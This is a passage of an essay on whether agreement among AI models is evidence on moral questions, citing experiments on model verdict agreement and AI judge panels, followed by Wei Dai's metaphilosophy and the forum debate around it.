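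Language models may agree because they are trained in similar ways on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's answers. They may also agree because they tend to favor the same verdict. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same verdict on 53.6 percent of disputes before any discussion. But GPT found the narrator not at fault in 84.9 percent of cases, and Gemini did so in 50.9 percent. If each had assigned its verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have found the same narrator not at fault about 43 percent of the time.

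Discussion between AI systems makes their agreement look stronger but doesn't necessarily add evidence. When all three main models took turns, they reached a consensus on nearly every dilemma, partly because GPT and Gemini tended to adopt verdicts they had just seen. Agreement is better evidence when each system answers before seeing the others' answers.

In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, adding AI judges didn't reliably improve accuracy, even on factual questions, whereas a weighted vote among human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When panels of AI judges lacked diversity, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This suggests that a panel's diversity matters more than its size, though models from different companies may still have been trained on the same books.

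Agreement among AI systems on a moral conclusion is more informative when their shared training would lead us to expect a different one. Today's models were trained on two centuries of argument for Bentham's conclusion that the law should not punish sex between men, and on the record of his side largely winning in Western countries, so their agreement with him adds little. It would be better evidence if a model trained only on texts from before 1785 reached the same conclusion. Disagreement between similar systems is also useful, because it shows that their common training has not settled the question.

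### Whether to understand philosophy first

All these plans try to get good philosophy from AI systems without first explaining what makes philosophy good. Wei Dai thinks people may need that explanation before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions. The subject is called metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers do when they reason and how to reason well. Such an explanation could give the ladder's graders a standard to apply and help determine which rules of reasoning carry over from forecasting to ethics.

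*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) describes how Dai came to the subject. His interest in science led him to probability theory, then to decision theory, and finally to the philosophical reasoning that decision theory seemed to come from. He reported making little progress alone and said almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. One person he had spoken to thought that making AI systems philosophically competent would not be very hard, but was too busy to publish the idea. Another expected to leave the questions to uploads (human minds running on computers).

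A commenter replied to Dai that people reason badly when they go too long without feedback from the world, and that founding a company would teach him more about philosophy than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and whether anyone had succeeded that way. The commenter said that practical work had clarified many things, including his own values. Feedback of this kind can correct beliefs about what a plan will achieve. Someone who funds a clinic will learn whether it saves lives, but she won't learn from its success whether she owed the money to strangers or to her children.

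The commenter also doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai accepted that this was possible. Another participant argued that it would make the work more urgent, because a more intelligent system can't discover the correct method if none exists. People would therefore need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand the questions over to AI systems.

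Dai's own slow progress suggests that a full theory of good philosophy could take a very long time to develop, and people already ask AI systems for moral advice. In his interview with Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed whether a good future requires people to come to agree on philosophical answers or well-designed institutions could be enough. Institutions that let rival moral views compete and kept major decisions reversible could limit the damage from bad philosophy without such a theory. Their designers would still have to decide whose interests count and which decisions are too dangerous to leave to trial and error.
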